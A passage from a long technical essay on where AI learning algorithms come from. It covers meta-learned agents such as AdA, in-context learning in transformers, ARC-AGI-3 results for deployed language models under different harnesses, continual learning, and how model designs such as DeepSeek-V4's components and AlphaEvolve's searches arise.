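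An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory. In training, AdA got one to six attempts at each task. Extra attempts raised its score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with no change to its weights. It typically tried combinations of objects, found one that worked, and then carried out the solution faster.

The researchers also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to human players. AdA improved over successive attempts at least as steeply as the humans did, especially over the first few. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. They could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which rarely comes up in XLand.

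AdA adapts at a human pace only after a great deal of training. The single-agent version trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than 400 years of play at its rate of 7.5 observations per second. The human players also came with evolved brains and a lifetime of learning. The experiment compares AdA and the humans after all this preparation, so it doesn't show that they took similar effort to produce.

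Human design mattered too. Plain recurrent networks like those of 2016 failed to adapt in XLand unless they were given *attention*, a mechanism that lets a network look up stored activations and weight them by their current relevance. Transformers, which rely on attention throughout, did best. A large transformer also learned poorly unless it first spent four billion steps copying a smaller trained agent. Without this copying, a network with 265 million weights in its transformer did much worse than one with 23 million.

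An automated curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA, which worked far better than choosing tasks at random. Bauer and colleagues point out that AdA therefore combines two of Clune's pillars, a learning algorithm that is itself learned and an automatic choice of training tasks. People still wrote the task generator and the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the weights.

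### Copying a learner from its records

A network can also acquire a learning procedure by imitation. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called *algorithm distillation*. Researchers run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and record everything each agent does, from its poor first attempts to its good final ones. They then train a transformer to predict the next action in these records. Finally, they fix the transformer's weights and give it a new task, where it continues a record of its own actions and rewards.

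The agents in the records improve over time, so to predict the next action well, the transformer must infer how good the agent is so far and what a slightly better one would do. When it continues its own record, it therefore acts slightly better than before, and those better actions become part of the record it continues next.

In one test, an agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a grid of 81 squares. The key and the door could each be on any square, which made 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer trained on 2,000 learning records and reached nearly the best possible score on tasks that were mostly new to it. A transformer trained only on expert play failed to learn in most settings, presumably because experts' records contain no improvement to imitate. The transformer's memory had to cover two to four episodes, because a shorter stretch shows too little improvement.

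The transformer could learn from less experience than the algorithm it copied. Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of some records, which made each recorded improvement larger, and the transformer learned to improve in larger steps. The original algorithm still finished with slightly higher scores.

People deserve more of the credit for this result than for the bandit networks, because the transformer's activations carry out an approximate copy of an algorithm that researchers wrote, such as UCB or DQN. Training only found the weights for the copy. A language model might pick up ways of learning similarly, since text contains many records of people correcting mistakes and getting better at things, but the experiment involved no language and so didn't test this.

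### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The transformers in these experiments improve, but we can't tell from their scores what their activations compute. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) studied a task simple enough to work out the computation. The input contains pairs of numbers x and y that follow a linear rule, and the network has to predict y for a new x.

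Take the rule y = 2x with two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and ask for y when x is 3. A learner that predicts wx could start with w at 0 and take a step of gradient descent:

change in w = (α/N) × the sum of (y − wx) × x

With N = 2 examples and a learning rate α of 0.2, the change is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The prediction for x = 3 is then 3.

Attention can get the same answer without ever storing w. It compares the new x with the x of each example by multiplying them, which gives 3 and 6. It then uses these products to weight the examples' y values:

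0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3

A second layer of attention can use the errors that remain after the first layer, which are 1 for the first example and 2 for the second. It adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, so the prediction rises to 4.5. Each further layer moves the prediction closer to the correct answer, 6.

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. The researchers then trained a single layer on random rules with ten inputs, never repeating a task. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, and its weights matched the construction apart from differences that don't affect the output. Deeper networks also corrected for the curvature of the error, which made them better than plain gradient descent.

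Training can therefore rediscover gradient descent inside a network, much as AutoML-Zero rediscovered it in code. The network also runs it efficiently, because a gradient step on this problem consists of multiplications that attention already performs. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expected a large run-time penalty for most algorithms inside networks but allowed for exceptions, including one involving attention, the update rule of a certain kind of memory network.

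It's much less clear that in-context learning in language models works by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues removed a standard part of attention and expected their account to cover only a limited part of a complex process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the supporting experiments trained models specifically to learn in context, whereas language models acquire the ability as a by-product. They also say that the hand-constructed weights differ from those of real language models. When they tested LLaMA-7B, in-context learning and gradient descent reacted differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's predictions in different ways.

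Researchers disagree about how transformers solve even the simple regression tasks. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which accounts for how quickly the slope changes. In the example above, such a method could reach the answer 6 in one step. In a typical language model, each word can draw only on earlier words. With this restriction, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the gradient-descent construction takes the examples one at a time with steps that never shrink, so it may not settle on the best answer. The survey describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

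### Byrnes's training problem

Byrnes has a more general reason to doubt that training will produce a powerful learner that also starts with a lot of knowledge. Suppose a network is trained to read a biology textbook and answer quiz questions. It can succeed by learning from the book or by using knowledge of biology it already has. The more of that knowledge it starts with, the less pressure training puts on it to learn from the book.

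Programmers can reward a network for knowledge alone by giving it no reference text to consult, which is how Byrnes describes GPT-3's training. He doesn't see how they could reward learning in a network that should also start with terabytes of knowledge. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to store that much knowledge.

A bandit network can know a great deal about bandits in general and still have to learn which arm is better, because that changes every game. This suggests that knowledge from training reduces the need to learn only where the answers stay the same. On its first attempt at new tasks, AdA did as well as an agent trained with only one attempt per task, so learning to adapt hadn't made it any less capable at the start.

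*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provides clear evidence of the problem Byrnes describes. The researchers designed artificial data that a transformer could predict in two ways, by using the examples in its input or by storing the answers in its weights. In-context learning appeared first, then faded as the model came to rely on its weights. Training error kept falling throughout, so stored knowledge was replacing learning because it worked better. This often happened across model sizes and datasets. Falling error during longer training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its ability to learn in context.

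Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning emerges when items in the training data come in bursts and many kinds of item are rare. It is stronger when an item's meaning varies. In news stories, for example, a surname may appear ten times in one article and hardly anywhere else, and it may refer to someone different in another article. A model can predict such text better if it learns who the person is from the article itself.

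The researchers got both in-context learning and stored knowledge in one model when the data followed a Zipfian distribution, in which the thousandth most common item appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. With such data, it makes sense to memorise the common items and use the context for the rest. Words in natural language roughly follow this distribution, which may be why language models can do both. The data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks. The recurrent networks trained on bandit games did learn in context, but their training directly rewarded them for improving within a game.

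The number of training tasks also affects whether a network learns to learn. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on varying numbers of tasks made from MNIST digits. With few tasks, the networks memorised them or learned to recognise which one they faced. From about 6,000 tasks, some runs produced networks that could also learn unfamiliar tasks. Other runs with the same number of tasks still produced networks that memorised, and almost none ended up in between, so chance in training can determine whether a network becomes a general learner.

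As the number of tasks grows, it becomes harder for a network of fixed size to memorise them all. Variety can therefore make it impossible to store all the answers in advance, as a small genome does in evolution. Byrnes considered limiting what a network can store, but thought this would conflict with the vast knowledge it needs. The conflict may be avoidable, because a network that can store terabytes would still have to learn if the world contained far more than that.

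So the training problem is real, but it depends on the data and isn't a general barrier. It should be worst for stable facts that appear in many documents, such as most of those in a biology textbook. Training puts much more pressure on a language model to pick up facts that matter in only one document, such as who owes money to whom in a story. That could make a model good at absorbing names, formats and small rules from its input but less good at building the concepts of a whole new field, which is the ability Byrnes cares about most.

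### Longer lifetimes, newer tasks and lasting progress

After training with at most six attempts per task, AdA kept improving for up to 13 attempts and then stopped. A longer memory by itself made no difference. When AdA was trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory, it kept adapting for more than half an hour. Byrnes expected GPT-3's limited input to keep it from expanding its knowledge indefinitely. AdA's results suggest that a larger input isn't enough unless training also rewards the model for using it.

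Training for long lifetimes takes a lot of computation, as Cotra's estimates for different episode lengths illustrated, and is technically hard. Miconi used evolution for his outer loop because each of his networks lived for 20,000 time steps, and tracing gradients through that many seemed infeasible. Duan and colleagues tested their network on randomly generated problems with ten situations and five actions. It earned 156.2 points over 10 episodes, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-made method, but fell behind over 100 episodes, with 1,913.7 points to the best hand-made method's 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suspect that longer problems are harder for the outer loop to solve.

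The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is mixed. In one of Laskin and colleagues' experiments, the good arms of a bandit were usually odd-numbered during training and even-numbered in the test. The transformer that had copied UCB did almost as well as UCB, while a network trained by Duan and colleagues' method adapted less well. AdA could make some use of another agent's demonstration, although its training had never included one, but it failed when a task needed a kind of tool use that its training had hardly covered. These learners can handle new combinations of familiar elements, and sometimes a reversed pattern, but they are far from being able to learn any subject a person could.

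There is even less evidence on whether gains build on one another. In a bandit game, the learner finds the best arm and then has little left to discover. AdA finds a solution and then gets faster at carrying it out. Neither has to form a concept, use it to form a harder one, and keep doing this for weeks.

Language models can improve an answer when their input contains their own earlier attempts and a score for each. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, prove that attention can combine these attempts in proportion to their scores, much as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, does. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. The proof concerns how a model uses the scores it has, so it doesn't show whether a hundred rounds would improve the answer much more than ten.

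It is also hard to tell whether a large model is learning a task or recognising one from its training data. *Learning without training* (2025) describes this as a central question in the field. The small experiments avoid this problem because the researchers control the training data and can hold tasks back. The experiments show that a network with fixed weights can learn, but not how much of a language model's improvement is learning, since its training text may have contained similar tasks.

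A convincing test of a large model would use a subject invented after its training ended, with later lessons that depend on earlier ones. The model would work through the lessons with fixed weights and any notes it had saved, while a copy learned the same material by updating its weights. If the fixed model learned later lessons faster because of the earlier ones, and learned as fast as the copy for weeks, that would remove Byrnes's strongest reason for expecting AGI to need constant changes to its weights.

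## What deployed language models show

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games released in March 2026, already provides part of such a test. The games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so an agent has to explore to work out how each one works and infer its goal (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026). The language models that play have fixed weights, so they can keep what they learn about a game only in their input, activations or notes.

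### One game, from code to play

In a game called s5i5, the player manipulates coloured mechanisms using spots on the screen that lengthen, shorten or rotate them, and has to find out which spot does what. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got far enough to write itself plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 are colours. The example comes from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

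Engineers wrote the network's architecture, its learning rule and the *harness*, which passes each screen to the model as text and sends the model's moves back. None of this code has to mention the game s5i5.

Pretraining turns a network with random weights into one that predicts text. Karpathy told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that the network gains two separate things from this, knowledge and small internal algorithms, including the ones behind in-context learning. At OpenAI, Karpathy had worked on an agent, built without pretraining, that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Such an agent starts by pressing keys at random, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. Developers now build web agents on top of language models.

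Reinforcement learning then changed the weights again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to reason privately before they reply or act. In a game, this training could strengthen habits such as testing one control at a time and remembering the result.

Astra's weights stayed the same while it played the game s5i5. It tried the controls, saw what changed and wrote notes that it could use later.

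The published scores cover only the finished model, so they don't show how much each stage contributed. But engineers wrote the training procedure, and that training, rather than any engineer, produced the procedure Astra uses to investigate a game.

### The dispute over pretraining

Karpathy compares pretraining to evolution because both provide built-in knowledge and ability. A zebra runs after its mother a few minutes after birth. It hasn't had time to learn this, so evolution must have built it in. Developers don't know how to run evolution, but they can give a network a lot of knowledge and ability by training it to imitate enough internet documents. Reinforcement learning can then build on these. He calls the resulting models "ghosts" rather than animals because they mimic people.

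Patel objected that a genome has room mainly for an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome must encode some learning algorithms. He thinks the knowledge language models gain from pretraining may even hold them back, and he would like to remove much of it and keep a *cognitive core* of problem-solving strategies.

He had just run into the problem while writing a small program for training chatbots. He used his own code to combine the gradients from eight processors, but the coding models he tried kept recommending the standard tool, which most code on the internet uses. Their stored knowledge interfered with learning from the code in front of them, much as Byrnes feared for networks that start out knowing a lot. Newer models have since replaced those of 2025, so the story illustrates the problem but doesn't show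 how common it still is.

Richard Sutton wants AI to learn from experience rather than from human text. Patel, who had interviewed him, put Sutton's case to Karpathy: an animal makes sense of the world from its own senses, without labels or language, and an AI system should be able to do the same without first absorbing a huge store of human text. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites David Silver and Sutton for the related worry that a model can't learn things people don't already know if it never interacts with its environment.

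Karpathy would love to see a single algorithm that learns everything this way, but he isn't sure that one exists. He says animals aren't an example, because evolution's outer loop shaped them and much of their apparent learning is the brain maturing. This is a good argument against starting from nothing, but it is weaker if people can write a good learning rule and some drives themselves, as Byrnes expects.

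Byrnes's comparison of training to a lifetime avoids Patel's objection, because both fill a learner with knowledge. But he doesn't think language models learn as people do. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says their abilities come overwhelmingly from a kind of imitation unlike anything in biology. A model that has learned to predict a word can output it, while a child who hears the word still has to find out how to move her mouth to say it. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and thinks it leaves models unable to work things out far beyond what people have done. He also rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" for what brains inherit, because he believes the cortex starts without useful skills.

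Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different things. Karpathy is concerned with what a system can do before it starts learning from rewards, Sutton with where its experience comes from, and Byrnes with who designed the learning rule. Byrnes is right that people designed the rule used in pretraining, and Karpathy is right that pretraining also produced an ability to learn that nobody designed.

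### Whether reinforcement learning revives the comparison

Karpathy calls reinforcement learning "terrible", though better than what came before, because it gets so little feedback from each attempt. If a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every step in those three more likely, including any mistakes.

When 3% of attempts succeed, finding out whether one of them succeeded conveys

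−0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.19 bits

so 100 attempts convey about 19 bits. If each attempt is 10,000 *tokens* long (a token is a word or part of one), the model has to write a million tokens to get those 19 bits.

This training resembles natural selection, more so as chains of thought get longer, because the model does more between one score and the next. It could produce a powerful learning algorithm that nobody wrote, as training on bandit games did on a small scale.

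Unlike evolution, reinforcement learning uses the content of the model's reasoning and keeps the improved weights. It also starts with a pretrained model, so the few bits of information in the score mostly have to select among abilities the network already has. Reinforcement learning therefore revives the idea that a crude score can shape an opaque learner, but gives much less support to the idea that the outer loop does most of the designing.

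Karpathy thinks people learn to solve problems differently, by going back over a solution once they find it and considering which parts went well. In 2025 he saw no equivalent in language models, although researchers had begun to publish attempts at one.

### The case that deployed models learn nothing

Dupoux and colleagues, working at Meta, think the approach leaves out something basic, because AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. If conditions arise that the training data didn't cover, human experts have to collect new data and rebuild the model. A larger training set can't fully solve this, because real life always contains rare cases and keeps changing. Children choose what to attend to and when to watch, act or ask for help. Engineers make the corresponding choices for AI models, so Dupoux and colleagues say the field has outsourced learning to people.

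They propose a system with three parts:

- *System A* learns from observation, for example by predicting what comes next. Pretraining on text is learning of this kind.
- *System B* learns from action, by trying things and seeing whether they bring it closer to a goal. Reinforcement learning belongs here.
- *System M* controls the other two. It decides which data they receive, what they try to achieve and whether they are learning or only acting.

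In a game like s5i5, System A would learn to predict how the screen changes after each press, and System B would learn which presses lead to success. System M might set B to explore while A's predictions were poor, and to plan once they were good. It could also replay stored experiences to both systems, as the brain does during sleep.

Systems A and B can help each other. System A gives B a compact description of the world, which leaves B fewer possibilities to search. System B collects the data that A needs and can test whether one event causes another or merely accompanies it. Language models already learn in both ways, but people fix the order, with a huge stage of prediction first and a separate stage of reinforcement learning after it.

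The three parts create a chicken-and-egg problem. Each needs the others to work reasonably well before it can do its own job. Dupoux and colleagues would solve this with an outer loop that searches for a good starting state. Let φ be a set of numbers that plays the role of a genome:

(A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ)

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

Init builds the three systems, A, B and M, and Env is the environment. A and B change with every learning step, while M stays the same for life. When the life ends, the outer loop scores the whole life and adjusts φ to improve the score. People would write only the score and the environments.

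This is close to Clune's plan, although he wants programs to generate the environments as well. System M also resembles Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, a fixed part of the brain that guides the part that learns. Byrnes, however, expects programmers to write the reward function, whereas Dupoux and colleagues want a search to find nearly everything.

They acknowledge that this could take a lot of compute. A whole life gives the outer loop only one data point, and they expect it to need millions of lives. At Cotra's raw figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime, a million lives would take 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimate for training Grok 4. They would therefore need learners that use less compute and simulations that run faster than real time. They also suggest starting in simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable.

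Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away. They say that researchers, engineers and students currently do the work of both System M and evolution, and on this point they agree with Byrnes.

### What fixed weights achieved

Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing how many trials people and machines need to learn a new video game. ARC-AGI-3 makes nearly this comparison, because its score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a human baseline. At release, the best model scored 0.50%. By 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, Astra scored 62.7%.

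All three results come from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness.

ARC Prize drew its human baseline from about 500 members of the public, taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games.

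A model that begins without the rules and finishes in half the usual number of moves has learned something, so the claim that it learns "essentially nothing" is true only of its weights. Dupoux and colleagues could reply that playing one game does not improve the weights for the next. They also propose a harder comparison, the number of hours a machine needs to learn a language as well as a child does.

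The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% involved different models, so it shows developers are getting better at training in-context learners. Developers can study 25 public games, and training models on similar games may explain part of the gain. Such training would still be an outer loop that produces a learner, as AdA's was, but the learner might be good mainly at puzzle games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

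### What memory adds

The two harnesses used the same trained model. The difference in scores therefore has to come from how the system handles information outside the weights. ARC Prize published results for six settings of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
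| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, more effort usually raised the score a lot. With the better memory, effort hardly affected the score, and even the lowest score was far above Astra's best in the Standard harness. The better memory also made the test cheaper, cutting the cost at maximum effort from $26,098 to $17,332.

OpenAI had investigated the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much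 output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The Decoder, a news site, reported that ARC Prize defended the official setup by saying that standard conditions make comparisons fair. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions the criticism that rival developers can't use Astra's special harness. These are good reasons to compare companies by the Standard score. The higher score is more relevant to whether a system with fixed weights can learn, because human players also keep their train of thought between moves. OpenAI uses both memory settings in its ordinary products, so they aren't tricks for these games.

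Some harnesses contain knowledge about particular games. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The strategy that people had supplied for the first game didn't transfer to the second.

Other harnesses supply a general method of investigation. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Retrodict, an agent that has to check each guess about the rules against everything it has seen before making another move. Another agent, baseline1, writes the rules as a program and uses it to plan. Their developers report scores of 99.9% and 99.0% on the public games, but ARC Prize has not verified these scores. Memory isn't enough by itself, since the agent OpenClaw scored only 5.2% with memory and code tools.

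Models can also learn from what other models have written. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public games by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Starting with what another learner has discovered is a simple form of culture, which Pope credits with speeding up human progress. However, this is a vendor's own result, and reading a game's manual is easier than investigating the game.

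Patel suggested a rough way to compare memory in the weights with memory in the input. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that comes to

(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits per token

The model stores about 320 kilobytes of activations for each token of a conversation, roughly 35 million times as much as its weights store per token of training data. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the conversation to working memory.

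The factor of 35 million greatly overstates how much more the model learns from a conversation. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record which one appeared. Most of the 320 kilobytes stored for each token holds the results of calculations that make the token easier to use. But at that rate, a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. A system that learns for months has to compress what it remembers or put some of it into the weights.

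### Changing the weights after deployment

Karpathy thinks people build up something like a context window during the day, and the brain moves part of it into longer-term storage during sleep. He suggests that a language model could similarly review what happened, generate practice material from it and train on that material. Each user might get a small set of extra weights, while the main network stayed the same.

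One danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training destroys old abilities. Suppose the network with one weight has learned the value 3, and a new task requires 5. Gradient descent moves the weight to 5, and the old answer is gone. *Elastic weight consolidation*, a method that Dupoux and colleagues mention, adds a penalty for moving away from old values. In this case the total error becomes

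(w − 5)² + λ(w − 3)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at w = (5 + 3λ)/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, the weight settles at 4, which is wrong for both tasks. A larger network has more room, because the method can protect the weights that matter most to old tasks and let others change. The designer still has to balance keeping old knowledge against learning new things.

Dupoux and colleagues list attempts from 2025 and 2026 to adapt language models, speech recognisers and robots during use. Some attempts train the system further while it works, and others only improve the information it looks up. They find the work exciting but call the results "minor variations over an overall rigid system", especially compared with a child who learns a whole language.

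The community leaderboard has one entry reported to carry changing weights from game to game. Its developer, known as Vansh, reported a score of 63.1% on the public games in May 2026, at a cost of $4,788. Earlier agents with fixed methods of searching logs or keeping a memory file had reported scores of 50.2% and 43.9%. By July, several agents that relied on records or code had reported scores of 99% or more. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of changing weights, because the agents differ in many other ways. A fair test would run the same model with and without weight changes and then check whether it had forgotten anything.

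Patel asked whether continual learning might emerge by itself if reinforcement learning covered many sessions and rewarded models for remembering earlier sessions. Karpathy was doubtful because a model starts every session from the same state. But a model that can read its old notes starts with somewhat different information, and training could teach it to keep better notes. This would extend the approach that worked for AdA, which kept adapting for longer after it was trained with longer lifetimes.

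Developers add lasting knowledge mainly by training and releasing new models. This is close to Rohin Shah's prediction, in his exchange with Byrnes, that models would be retrained periodically and their weights would stay fixed in between.

### Byrnes's expectation in 2026

In 2021, Byrnes thought training was unlikely to produce a network that could keep extending its knowledge while its weights stayed fixed. He expected programmers to leave the human-written learning algorithm running instead. Astra is evidence against this view for tasks that fit into a session, since it can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need.

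Astra can also build on what it has already worked out. In a maze game called tu93, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. Astra wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened. This is a modest example of new knowledge building on old, which Byrnes considered essential to understanding.

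But the harness results also support part of Byrnes's argument. He had warned that a notebook would be a poor substitute for a mechanic's organised knowledge. At maximum effort, Astra scored more than a third lower in the Standard harness, where it had to rely on its notes, than with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter solved this problem for a puzzle game, but that doesn't show that a system can accumulate thousands of connected facts over months and still find the ones it needs.

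Byrnes still thinks some tasks are far beyond language models, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He also argues that billions of them could run for thousands of years without inventing language, unless their training data already contained it. People invented both language and science from scratch. He expects superintelligent AI built on brain-like principles in 5 to 25 years, though he allows that it could arrive earlier or later than that.

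The company example is a demanding test of learning over years, but it also tests other skills, such as planning and dealing with people. Byrnes's claim that models can't get far beyond existing human thought has become harder to defend. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. If so, the model can't have copied the solution from its training text. He could answer that a proof works within an established subject with clear standards of success, whereas people also create new subjects. The evidence from deployed models contradicts his 2021 forecast for short, well-defined problems, but it doesn't settle whether fixed weights are enough for learning that continues for months or years.

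## How AI research finds its designs

Before a model like Astra can learn anything, its developers have to choose a design. Companies that keep their models' weights private usually publish little about the architecture, but those that release the weights often describe the whole design, so outsiders can trace where its parts came from.

### The origins of one model's parts

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), names the model's main components, most of which have a publicly documented history.

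| Component | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention (CSA and HCA) | Merges the stored activations of neighbouring tokens, which makes long inputs cheaper | People invented it |
| Expert routing (DeepSeekMoE) | Sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks | People invented it, and DeepSeek later changed the scoring formula |
| Activation function (SwiGLU) | Shapes the signal inside each subnetwork | People built it around Swish, a formula that a search had found |
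| Links between layers (mHC) | Carry signals past each layer | People invented them |
| Optimiser (Muon) | Turns slopes into changes to the weights | People invented it, and a program tuned three of its numbers |
| Reinforcement learning method (GRPO) | Compares several answers to one question and reinforces the better ones | People invented it |

Swish is the only entry that an automated search found. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le had a program combine simple functions, and the best result was x × sigmoid(βx). Other researchers had already proposed the version with β = 1, so the search partly rediscovered a human idea.

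Muon is a good example of tuning. Adam adjusts each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole table of weights at once, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains. An update to such a table is usually strong in some directions and weak in others, and Muon makes it about equally strong in all of them. It does this by repeatedly replacing each strength s with

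as + bs³ + cs⁵

DeepSeek takes eight steps with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, and then swings between about 0.7 and 1.1. Two more steps with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5 bring it to 1.01 and then 1.00. Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon in 2024, says he found the first three numbers with an improvised gradient-based search. People came up with the idea of equalising the directions and the form of the formula.

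The links between layers are a good example of human design. In an earlier version, each layer used a table of numbers to mix several parallel streams of signals, and DeepSeek's engineers found that training often became unstable when they stacked many layers. If every layer made a signal 10% larger, 60 layers would make it about 300 times larger. The engineers therefore required each table to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. Such tables can't amplify the signal, no matter how many are applied in a row. Turing expected an experimenter to beat evolution in this way, by tracing a weakness to its cause and thinking of a remedy.

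One model is a very small sample. A technical report mostly lists the ideas that worked, so searches over settings may be more common than the table shows, and secretive companies may use search more than DeepSeek does. Checking a few more open models wouldn't help much, because developers borrow from each other. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another developer's model that also uses Muon, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps its predecessor's type of expert routing. Counting components also doesn't show how much each one matters.

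Still, the table fits Byrnes's account better than Clune's, and designs of this kind have achieved a lot. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or an average factor of about 2.5 per year.

### Search steered by a language model

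AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, so nearly all the changes were useless. A language model trained on a large amount of code can suggest more sensible changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls models in this role "intelligent mutation operators".

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AlphaEvolve*. It works like this:

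1. A user writes a program that scores candidates, supplies a first version of the code, and marks the parts that may change.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and gives them to a language model along with their scores.
3. The model proposes edits to particular lines.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program, starting with quick tests so that bad candidates fail early.
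5. It stores the program and its score in a database that keeps good programs of different kinds, and returns to step 2.

The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones. It needed thousands of suggestions, whereas its predecessor FunSearch needed millions, so it could use about 100 compute-hours to test each candidate. If a compute-hour means an hour on one of the processor cores that DiscoRL used, each test could take up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is a lot for a search, but only about a fifty-thousandth of Cotra's figure for a human lifetime.

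In one of the projects, AlphaEvolve searched for a learner that could find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible. The method also had to work on larger tables. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that looks for such methods by gradient descent. Over 15 rounds of changes, it altered the optimiser, the starting values, the error and the amount of random noise. Several of the changes, such as replacing Adam with its variant AdamW, were familiar techniques, much like the ones AutoML-Zero rediscovered. Together, the changes produced a program that found a method with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the record that had stood for 56 years.

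### What AlphaEvolve improved at Google

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on Google's own computing:

| Target | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | That part runs 23% faster, and training takes 1% less time |
| Attention in a transformer that Google runs at scale | 32% faster |
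| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Removes unnecessary bits, a saving that other design tools also found |

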